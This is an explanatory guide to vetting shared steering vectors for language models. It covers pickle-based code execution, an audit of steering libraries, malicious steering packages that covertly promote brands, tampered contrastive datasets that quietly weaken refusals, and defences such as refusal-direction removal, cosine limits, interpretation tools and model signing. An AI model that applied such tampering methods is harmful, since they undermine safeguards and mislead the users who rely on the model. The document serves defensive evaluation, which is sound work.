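Some published vectors need an extra number that isn't in the vector. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues use a direction u of length 1 and calculate the strength at each token:

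c = z − h·u

Here z is the average value of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z is 3 and u is (1, 0, 0), the activation (0.5, 2, 1) gets a strength of 2.5 and (4, 2, 1) gets −1, so both end up with 3 as their first number. Someone who receives u without z can still add it at a fixed strength, but that isn't the method the publisher tested.

### Combining vectors

When a user loads several vectors, llama.cpp adds them together at each layer. One early set of fiction vectors came with example commands that combine four of them, with "positive" and "law" at −1 and "dark" and "chaos" at 1. A milder version uses 0.5 in place of 1. The makers say a model can take a strength of about 1.5 or 2 before it starts to repeat gibberish. They advise using 0 for any trait the user doesn't want.

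Lowering each strength keeps the combined vector from getting too long. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a combined length of √4 = 2, so at a strength of 0.5 each they push the model about as far as one vector at full strength. The combined length is greater when vectors point in similar directions, as less "positive" and more "dark" probably do. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, those two have a combined length of about 1.73 at full strength.

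Stolfo and colleagues combine vectors by adding each one at the layer where it works best on its own, rather than adding them all at one layer. They cite earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues, which had little success merging several vectors into one. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, their method improved both the format and the length of answers. In another test, it made the model better at both writing in lowercase and avoiding a given word. They expect problems when instructions conflict.

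To do the same in llama.cpp, a user would need a separate file for each trait, covering only that trait's layer. The files would then end at different layers, which caused older versions of llama.cpp to skip all but the first.

Subtracting a vector is sometimes better than adding one for the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues made vectors from instructions not to use a certain word, but those vectors pointed towards the word, so adding them made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector made from instructions to include the word worked. If a downloaded vector has a name like "no clichés", it is worth trying both adding and subtracting it.

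### Hewitt's two experiments

Lowering a vector's strength seems safe if a smaller strength gives less of the trait, and adding two vectors seems safe if the sum combines both traits. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has set out similar claims as part of the linear representation hypothesis.

Hewitt found optimised vectors that are counterexamples to both claims. One vector steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, without steering towards the other three. One of these tasks is to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt chose this task because the model's ordinary answers tend to be positive. Hewitt also found two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

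A small calculation shows how a network could do this. Suppose steering sets a number x inside the model, and a later layer computes

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The result is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. Any behaviour that depends on f appears only at strengths near 2. Two vectors that each add 1 to x would not affect that behaviour separately, but would trigger it together. Real models contain many calculations with similar kinks, and gradient descent can search for vectors that exploit them.

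Testing a vector at one strength only shows how it behaves at that strength. If a publisher tests a vector at 1, a user who turns it down to 0.5 can't assume that the result will be half the trait. Nor can the user assume that vectors tested one at a time will have the same effects when combined. Changing the layer range or adding an overlapping vector also changes the total strength, even if the user keeps the same strength setting. Hewitt recommends relying on thorough evaluation instead of assuming linearity. For a downloaded file, this means testing the exact strength and combination that the user intends to run.

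Someone could object that most shared vectors are averages, which they consider more natural than optimised vectors. Hewitt rejects that distinction unless someone can define it, but accepts that the experiments don't rule out that some directions are truly linear.

Practical evidence partly supports the objection. Bhandari and Wade's vectors were mean differences, and outside their usable range the models ran on, repeated themselves or stopped. These failures are far from proportional, but they are much easier to notice than a fluent answer to a different task. No one has shown a mean-difference vector switching between four tasks. Still, recipients can rely on this objection only if they know how the vector was made. PSYCTL, for instance, supports both averaging and optimisation, and recipients can't tell from the numbers alone which method produced them.

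## Trusting the file and the software that loads it

Downloading a steering vector carries two risks. The file may not be the one the publisher released, because someone has replaced it or uploaded an altered copy under a similar name. Opening the file may also run malicious code. These risks need separate checks, because a file with a valid signature can still run malicious code, and a file that contains only numbers can still come from an impostor.

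### Why opening a file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for `.pt` files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling functions installed on the computer. Normally these functions rebuild a tensor, PyTorch's term for an array of numbers, but a malicious file could call others that delete files or start another program. The functions run as soon as someone loads the file, and the result can still be a working vector. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns of such attacks and suggests loading models only from people and organisations the user trusts.

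A safetensors file contains no such instructions. It starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. GGUF files have a similar layout with extra fields for settings, and JSON files are plain text. A program that reads any of these formats should only copy values into memory. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

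Even when the file uses a plain format, the program that reads it can have bugs. Suppose the program sets aside memory for 1,024 numbers, but the file contains 4,096. If the program doesn't check the size, it writes the other 3,072 over whatever is next in memory, which can crash it or, in the worst case, let an attacker run code. Users therefore still need to keep the software up to date.

A `.pt` file can also be fairly safe to open. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* includes a restricted "weights only" reader, which accepts only what it needs to rebuild tensors and similar data. The risk depends on which reader the steering library uses, which you can't tell from the file's name. People who write their own loading code can turn on the restricted reader with `weights_only=True`.

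### An audit of eight steering libraries

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight open-source steering tools. The audit covered how each tool checks the files it loads, what those files can reach, and whether anything monitors the model while it runs. The table gives part of the results.

| Tool | File format | Can run code on loading | Has access to the user's files |
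|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle (`.pt`) | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and `.pt` | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No | No |

None of the eight checks a signature or a hash (a code computed from a file's contents), so none would detect a replaced vector. All of them can change the activations at any layer by any amount, and none monitors the model's output for signs of tampering.

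The more serious findings are that four tools can run code when they load a vector file and that none checks where a file came from. The others matter less. A tool has to change activations to steer, so access to every layer isn't a flaw in itself. The missing size limit is mainly a risk to the quality of the text. Access to the user's files is normal for a Python program, and a vector file can exploit it only if loading the file runs code.

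However, one of the four "yes" entries doesn't quite fit the file formats. Yan and colleagues describe all four tools as pickle-based, but they list only GGUF and JSON for EasySteer. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) say they built a reworked version of pyreft into their software. If that version still uses pickle, the "yes" for EasySteer makes sense for vectors trained with it, but a plain GGUF vector should carry less risk.

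The "no" in the entry for rotalabs-steer is odd in the opposite way. Rotalabs' *Core API Reference* confirms that the library saves each vector as a `.pt` file with a JSON file beside it. The "no" could be right if the library uses PyTorch's restricted reader, but the reference doesn't mention one. Until that is clear, it is safer to assume that loading a `.pt` file from this library could run code.

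Other entries need some context:

- **steering-vectors:** In steering-vectors' *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, the class that holds a vector has no function for saving or loading it. Users have to choose their own method, and the risk depends on that choice.
- **vLLM-Lens:** The examples in *vLLM-lens* send a vector to the model's server along with each request. If the server unpacks it with pickle, the main risk is to whoever runs the server.
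- **IBM activation-steering:** The documentation in Lee's *activation_steering* gives `.svec` as the file ending, where the audit has JSON. Both can be right, because a file ending doesn't determine the format.

Yan and colleagues don't give version numbers or explain how they tested each entry, so the table is more useful as a list of things to check than as a guide to which tools are safe.

### Packages that decide when to steer

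Some downloads include rules for when to steer as well as a vector, which can be useful for tasks such as content moderation. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) developed conditional activation steering for such uses in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. In the accompanying IBM library, users set the conditions and thresholds themselves, and the vector file holds only directions and some details about them. EasySteer lets developers add their own steering algorithms and limit them to certain tokens or contexts.

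Using a package that comes with its own rules requires more trust than using a bare vector. A vector applied at a fixed strength makes the same addition whatever the prompt is about, so it can't include a rule that switches it off during tests. A package can treat different subjects differently, so good results on one subject are weak evidence about the others. Yan and colleagues built packages that made models refuse harmful requests, as advertised, but also promote a chosen brand when answering shopping questions.

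Publishers make steering vectors safer to use by releasing the numbers in a plain format and the rules as readable code. Hanish's *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1* does this for an early OpenAI model. The vectors are in a safetensors file, and the page shows the code that prepares them. The code keeps the 12 largest entries of a vector, reduces them to their signs and rescales the result. Anyone can read these few lines before running them. If a package stores its rules in a pickle file or downloads more code when it starts, users should treat it as cautiously as any other unknown program.

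### Filtering activations at run time

Yan and colleagues also propose a defence called Scrubbing. While the model runs, Scrubbing suppresses unusual changes to the activations and adjusts how they develop from layer to layer. The researchers report that it reduced the success rate of their malicious packages by 80% in the configuration they tested.

This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's experiments section covers the audit and the attack but not the defence. The paper doesn't show which models the 80% refers to or how much Scrubbing weakens steering that the user wants. The second omission matters because legitimate steering is also an unusual change to the activations.

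Yan and colleagues' measure of success adds to the difficulty because it counts every answer that mentions the brand. Models with no package installed already mentioned five of the six brands in at least 20% of answers, and an 80% reduction would leave a success rate of at most 20%. Either the defence also removed mentions the model would have made anyway, or the 80% figure measures something else.

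A related filter comes with clearer results. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering* is for networks that someone has trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger, not for steering files. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) first finds a set of directions linked to the attack, then removes the part of the final layer's activation that lies along them:

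h' = h − γVVᵀh

The columns of V are the directions, and γ sets how much of them to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With a single direction, this is the projection formula that DwarfStar 4 uses. The table shows the effect of removing more directions.

| Directions removed | Accuracy on normal inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 94.0% | 1.2% |
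| 50 | 92.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 57.0% | 1.2% |

Removing just ten directions stops nearly all the attacks and barely harms the network. Removing 100 ruins the network and stops no more attacks than removing 18. However, the filter only works if the user already has the attack's directions, and someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar package doesn't.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change and marks it "ok" or "infected", according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A missing mark does not mean the file passed, because the scan may still be pending or may have failed. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it.

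For pickle files, the site also lists the functions that each file imports. A steering vector file should need only the few that rebuild tensors, so a function that runs system commands would be a clear warning. Hugging Face also uses Picklescan, which checks files against a list of dangerous functions. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs, who calls such lists "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. The firm had found two malicious PyTorch models on the site.

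Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, instead blocks every import except those on a list of safe ones (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). This should suit steering vectors well because loading them requires so few functions.

Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan files on the site. Protect AI's scanner detects attacks in pickle files and in Keras, another model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes checks added since the partnership began in October 2024, including one for unsafe archives. Hugging Face points out that code in a weights file isn't always malicious, so JFrog examines any code it finds instead of flagging all of it.

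These scanners look for malicious code, not for what a vector does to a model, so a safetensors file that removes a model's refusals should pass them all. Yan and colleagues criticise sharing platforms for not verifying uploaders, signing vectors or checking how they affect a model. Hugging Face supports signed uploads but doesn't require them.

### Opening an unfamiliar file

The easiest precaution is to choose a safetensors or GGUF version if the publisher offers one. If there is only a `.pt` file, the user can convert it in a container or virtual machine, which keeps programs separate from the rest of the computer. This environment should have no internet connection and no access to passwords or personal files. Inside it, the user opens the vector with PyTorch's restricted reader, saves the numbers as safetensors, and copies out only the new file.

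It also helps to check the file's size. A vector for 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each takes up about 524 KB at four bytes per number. A file several times larger must contain something else. The extra data may be harmless, such as additional vectors, but it is worth checking before using the file.

A file that was safe last month may have changed since. The quick-start example from Rotalabs downloads a refusal vector by name without specifying a version, so it fetches whatever is there at the time. Hugging Face's Python library can fetch one particular version instead (the names here are made up):

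```
hf_hub_download(repo_id="someone/vectors", filename="gloomy.safetensors", revision="COMMIT_ID")
```

Here `COMMIT_ID` stands for the code that identifies one saved version of the repository. The user can also record the file's SHA-256 hash after testing it, then compare hashes before each use. Changing even one number in the vector changes the hash, so the comparison shows whether the file has changed since the test. A hash published next to the file is weaker protection, because someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

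The same applies to steering software. The developers of the *saklas* library renamed it drowse.ai, and the last release under the old name installs the new package. This change was harmless and they explained it clearly, but it shows how an automatic update can install a package the user never chose. Users who want to keep the old package can specify version 5.3.0. The page also has a reminder that PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, doesn't audit them.

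### Signing a release

A signature shows who released a file, which a hash alone can't do. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as supporting any format and size, so it should work for a small vector file too. OpenSSF has since published a specification for the signatures and credits contributors from companies including Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft (OpenSSF, 2025).

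The tool computes a hash for every file in a release and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest. To verify the release, the recipient's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If someone has changed a file since the publisher signed the manifest, the file's hash no longer matches.

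Publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free service that links the signature to an existing online account. According to Google (2025), publishers who use Sigstore don't have to protect a key for years, and anyone can check a public log for suspicious signatures. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the identity that the user expects as an input. The identity matters because an impostor can also produce a valid signature under a different name.

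Some steering software already comes with this kind of proof. PyPI's page for vLLM-Lens has a signed record that links the release to an exact version of the code in a UK government repository, while the last saklas release has no such record. These records cover the library but not the vectors that people load into it, and the audit found no checks on those vectors.

Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signatures protect stored model files, but not the origin of the training data or what the model produces. The publisher of a steering vector can partly address this by including the contrastive pairs and the extraction script in the same signed release, so that recipients can recompute the vector and compare it with the published one. The signature would still show only that the pairs came from the publisher, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial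 Attack Surface* (2026) points out that people who use shared pairs already tend to trust them without checking.

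## Trusting the examples and the direction they produce

A user can check a shared dataset by recomputing the vector from the published pairs, reading the texts, and trying the vector on ordinary prompts. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026), Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues designed tampered datasets to pass these checks. The resulting vectors raised compliance with harmful requests to between 20% and 55%. With vectors made the same way from untampered datasets, compliance stayed below 11% in seven of eight cases.

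### What the usual checks prove

Recomputing proves that the published vector is the average difference between these texts in this model, which rules out a calculation error or a swapped vector file. It doesn't show whether the texts contain an unwanted contrast, which a correct calculation would also put in the vector.

Quantisation also makes a match harder to judge, because rounding the weights changes the activations slightly. A user with a 4-bit copy can't expect the recomputed vector to match the published one exactly, even if the publisher is honest. The easiest solution is to use the recomputed vector and ignore the published file.

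Reading the texts can reveal honest mistakes, as in the LessWrong dataset whose notes differed in two ways instead of one. But the vector depends on the model's activations, and these may reflect consistent differences between the two sets of texts that mean nothing to a reader. The study doesn't report a test with human readers, so it is unclear how often a careful reader would become suspicious.

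Trying the vector on ordinary prompts shows whether it produces the advertised behaviour, but not how it affects prompts the user didn't try. The vectors in the study made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold text. Tampering changed how often these behaviours appeared on harmless prompts by at most 11 percentage points. The two largest changes were increases, so a user who compared the two versions might have preferred the tampered one.

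Only the lowercase vector for Gemma would have failed this check. Even its honest version produced lowercase text in just 14% of answers, so the failure would have indicated a weak vector rather than tampering. Checking fluency would not have revealed the tampering either, and seven of the eight tampered vectors were between 4% shorter and 20% longer than the honest ones.

### Screening the texts with a language model

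Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that seemed harmful or tampered with. It flagged 17 of the 960 tampered texts, all 128 harmful prompts included as a control, and none of the 448 harmless prompts and original texts.

Those 960 texts came from 24 datasets of 40 texts each. There were 17 flags, so at least seven datasets had no flagged text. Eleven of the flags were on versions of the same original text.

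A flag is still useful, because the screen flagged no honest text. But a lack of flags is weak evidence that a dataset is safe, especially since a dishonest publisher could run the same screen first and leave out whatever it flags.

### Removing the refusal direction

Another defence works on the vector itself. It requires the refusal direction, which the researchers computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at the layer where they would add the steering vector. They subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one, the reverse of the usual order, so their direction makes the model less likely to refuse. Either version works for the removal:

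v' = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction rescaled to length 1. This is the projection formula again, but it changes the steering vector once instead of the activations at every token.

Suppose the vector v is (2, 0, 1) and r is (0, 0, 1). Then v·r is 1 and the length of v is √5, so their cosine similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Subtracting (v·r)r = (0, 0, 1) from v leaves (2, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with r. If the advertised trait lies along the first coordinate, the vector keeps its full effect on that trait.

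This removes a share of the squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which is 0.2 in the example. In the study, the honest vectors had cosines of at most 0.10 with the refusal direction, so they lost no more than 1% of their squared length. The tampered vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59, so they lost about 5% to 35%.

Removing the direction lowered the tampered vectors' rate of harmful answers by 9 to 51 percentage points. On average, this closed about 82% of the gap between the tampered and honest vectors. For example, if an honest vector had a rate of 5% and a tampered one 45%, closing 82% of the gap would lower the tampered vector's rate to about 12%, which is still more than twice the honest rate.

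The advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 points. On honest vectors, excluding the weak lowercase one, the removal changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 5 points and the advertised behaviour by at most 2. A user can therefore apply the removal without first deciding whether a vector is suspicious.

### Setting a limit on the cosine

A user can also reject a vector, rather than repair it, if its cosine with the direction that weakens refusal is too high. The average cosines in the study suggest that a limit between 0.10 and 0.22 would separate the honest vectors from the tampered ones, but a dishonest publisher who knows the limit can stay below it.

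Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on the lowercase vector for Llama 3.1 8B, where tampering had its largest effect. With a limit of 0.10, the most effective tampered vectors made the model comply with 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the untampered vector and 55% for tampered vectors with no limit. With a looser limit of 0.30, the rate was 8.3%.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one trait in one model. The adaptive attempt also targeted the same direction that the limit measures, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a vector that weakened refusals in some other way.

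A vector made in good faith for a trait such as sycophancy can overlap with this direction by accident, so a high cosine similarity doesn't prove tampering either. The cause of the overlap may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the vector.

### How far these defences reach

These results come from two models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the tampering had a single target. Evidence from other models suggests that the removal will often do less. With ordinary vectors, it undid at most about a quarter of the average effect on harmful answers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 82%, because Li and colleagues included jailbreaks and counted changes in both directions. But the difference makes sense, because most of the tampered vectors' effect came from one known direction, while an ordinary vector may affect refusal in several ways.

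Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why some of the effect remains. Refusal may involve more than one direction, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also turn what is left of the vector into a change in refusal, even if it was at right angles to the refusal direction when it was added.

There is good evidence for the first explanation. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, in the activations of every model tested, regions of up to five dimensions in which all the directions control refusal. The directions that span such a region are at right angles to one another, so a vector can have a cosine of 0 with the refusal direction the user measured and still lie along another refusal direction.

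The direction also depends on the choice of prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things the model can't do. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves about 87% of the other's length.

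When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals from the activations, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. Someone who wants to clean a vector should therefore compute the refusal direction from many kinds of harmful request, not just questions about weapons.

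Despite their different angles, the 11 directions had similar effects when the researchers added them. Each made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. They differed mainly in how the models refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Because a small cosine with one refusal direction doesn't guarantee a small effect on refusal, it's worth testing the model's answers too.

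The biggest limitation is that a defender has to know what to look for. Removing the refusal direction won't help against a vector with a different hidden purpose. Testing refusals won't reveal that purpose either, since models using Yan and colleagues' brand-promoting packages still refused harmful requests. A user could compute a direction for each purpose they suspect, but the number of possible purposes is unlimited.

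### Putting a direction into words

Some newer tools take an activation or a direction and produce readable text, without needing a list of possibilities to check. One is the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, called the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

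FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may describe a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, so it makes sense to generate several descriptions and look for what they have in common.

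Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on activations from real text, but a steering vector is a difference between activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog (Lin and Chanin, 2026), reports that the verbaliser produced some passable descriptions when given bare directions from sparse autoencoders, though Lin and Chanin didn't know why. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each for a single layer. People using other models may have to train their own with Anthropic's published code.

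### Writing examples instead of descriptions

A tool from November 2026 produces example texts instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts whose activations point along a given direction. They call it a MAEM, short for Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel. Its training rewards a text x according to the best match at any of its tokens:

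s(v, x) = max cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. If the direction is (2, 0, 0) and a text of two tokens has the activations (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0), the cosines are 0.58 and 0.95, so the text scores 0.95, the larger of the two. Anyone with the original model can run the text and check this score, but they can't check a written description as directly.

The researchers tested both tools on vectors whose concepts they knew. They computed 334 mean-difference vectors for concepts in ordinary text, each from 48 positive and 48 negative examples, and used gradient descent to train 119 vectors for persona behaviours such as narcissism. GPT-5.6 Sol then read eight texts from each method, except for the J-lens, which supplies a list of words, where it read a single summary. It tried to pick the right concept from ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of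 the time.

| Method | Text concepts | Persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Reading the steered model's own output | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Searching 10 million tokens of web text for the closest matches | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between the MAEM and the NLA are small enough to be due to chance. The third row is the most useful for someone without either tool. For that row, the researchers steered the model with an empty prompt and gave the judge the resulting text. This worked nearly as well as the tools for text concepts and at least as well for personas, but the results depend heavily on the steering strength. The figures in the table come from adding a vector as long as a typical activation. At a quarter of that strength, the judge identified only 31% of the text concepts and 24% of the personas.

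Both tools did much worse on specialised subjects, identifying about 70% of the concepts from computer code and 42% to 50% of those from mathematics. Concepts about form were also hard to identify. For a vector representing structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were about politics and the judge based its answer on the subject.

A separate test came closer to the problem of a hidden purpose. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to make the model produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of Norway. They gave the MAEM the direction that each adapter adds to the activations. At least one of the hidden words appeared in 85% of the MAEM's texts when the trigger was an ordinary word, but in only 21% when it was a three-digit code.

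### Why a description can miss the danger

Each vector in these tests represented one known concept. A tampered vector has a hidden effect as well as the advertised one, and the hidden part may be small. A cosine of 0.22 to 0.59 with the refusal direction means 65% to 95% of the vector's squared length lies in other directions. A tool could correctly describe such a vector as "Spanish" and miss the part that weakens refusals. The judge also chose from ten candidates that included the right answer, and a user trying to find an unknown purpose has no such list.

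Descriptions can also miss a concept because they are based on activations from the wrong layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether an NLA would mention them. They had trained the NLA on layer 24, but it mentioned the concepts more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that received activations from 28 layers did better.

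Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the NLA's false claims by rewarding accurate statements near the end of training, but this made it less likely to mention the added concepts. Someone who uses it to check a vector may therefore get fewer false warnings but miss more real problems.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Rebuilding an activation from a description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does in the model. For example, a natural language autoencoder may describe an activation as the model's belief that it is being tested when the activation reflects the artificial style of the prompt. Making the prompt more realistic would change the activation in either case, so that experiment can't show which explanation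 is correct.

The objection applies to steering vectors too. A description might correctly identify the kind of text a vector came from, but not how the model will respond if a program adds the vector while the model processes a request for malware. MAEM texts have a similar limitation, because a model steered with a direction won't necessarily write text like the text that produced the direction.

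Šekrst and Geld consider intervention a better test: changing something inside the model and observing whether the output changes as predicted. This takes a lot of work for most questions about a model's internals, but it is easy for a steering vector because adding the vector is the intervention. Descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to test. If several mention medicine, the user can ask the steered model medical questions.

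### How many harmful prompts are enough

Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that people should test shared vectors on adversarial prompts as well as ordinary ones. A handful of prompts isn't enough, because if a vector makes a model comply with 20% of harmful requests, the model still has about an 11% chance of refusing all of the first ten. With 30 prompts, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Even if the model refuses all of 100 prompts, its true compliance rate could be as high as about 3%.

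Public collections make this practical. JailbreakBench, which Li and colleagues used, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A language model can score the answers. The three judges in the June 2026 study agreed unanimously on 96% of answers, so one judge is probably enough for a first test. The judges were told to count looping or incoherent answers as safe, so a vector can seem harmless at a high strength only because the model no longer writes coherent answers.

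### A checklist for an unfamiliar vector

The checks that take the least effort come first. For a simple trait, writing new pairs may be quicker than completing the list, but even a vector made from your own pairs needs the tests in steps 6 to 9.

1. **Check the file and the software.** Make sure that the file is safe to open and came from the expected publisher, and keep a record of its exact version.
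2. **Read the pairs.** Look for anything besides the trait that differs between the two sides, and ask a language model to flag suspicious texts. Treat a flag as a reason to stop, but don't treat a lack of flags as a pass.
3. **Recompute the vector.** Compare it with the published one, then use the recomputed copy. If the publisher hasn't released the pairs, steps 2 and 3 are impossible and the tests of behaviour matter more.
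4. **Measure the overlap with refusal.** Compute the refusal direction on the same model and layer, using many kinds of harmful request. A cosine above about 0.10 with the direction that weakens refusal deserves an explanation. For a vector that you plan to use at a negative strength, reverse its sign first.
5. **Remove the overlap.** Skip this step only if you want the vector to change refusals. Use the cleaned vector in all the tests that follow.
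6. **Try ordinary prompts.** Compare the answers with the unsteered model's, and check their quality as well as the trait.
7. **Try at least 100 harmful prompts at several strengths.** Include the strength you plan to use, about half of it and about one and a half times as much, because effects don't always grow in proportion to strength. Run the prompts both plainly and inside known jailbreaks, which can expose a weakness that plain requests miss. Compare every result with the unsteered model's, and count incoherent answers separately.
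8. **Try harmless prompts that sound dangerous.** A question about how to kill a computer process is a good example. If the steered model refuses many of these, the vector or the cleaning has made it too cautious.
9. **Test the subjects that matter for your use.** For a shopping assistant, ask for product recommendations with and without the vector and count the brands. For a news summariser, look for changes in political slant.
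10. **Look for an unexpected theme.** Steer the model with an empty prompt at a fairly high strength and read what it writes. Use an NLA or a MAEM as well if one exists for the model. If a theme appears that the label doesn't explain, go back to step 9 and test it.
11. **Repeat steps 6 to 9 after any change.** This includes a new version of the model, a different strength or layer range, and a second vector.
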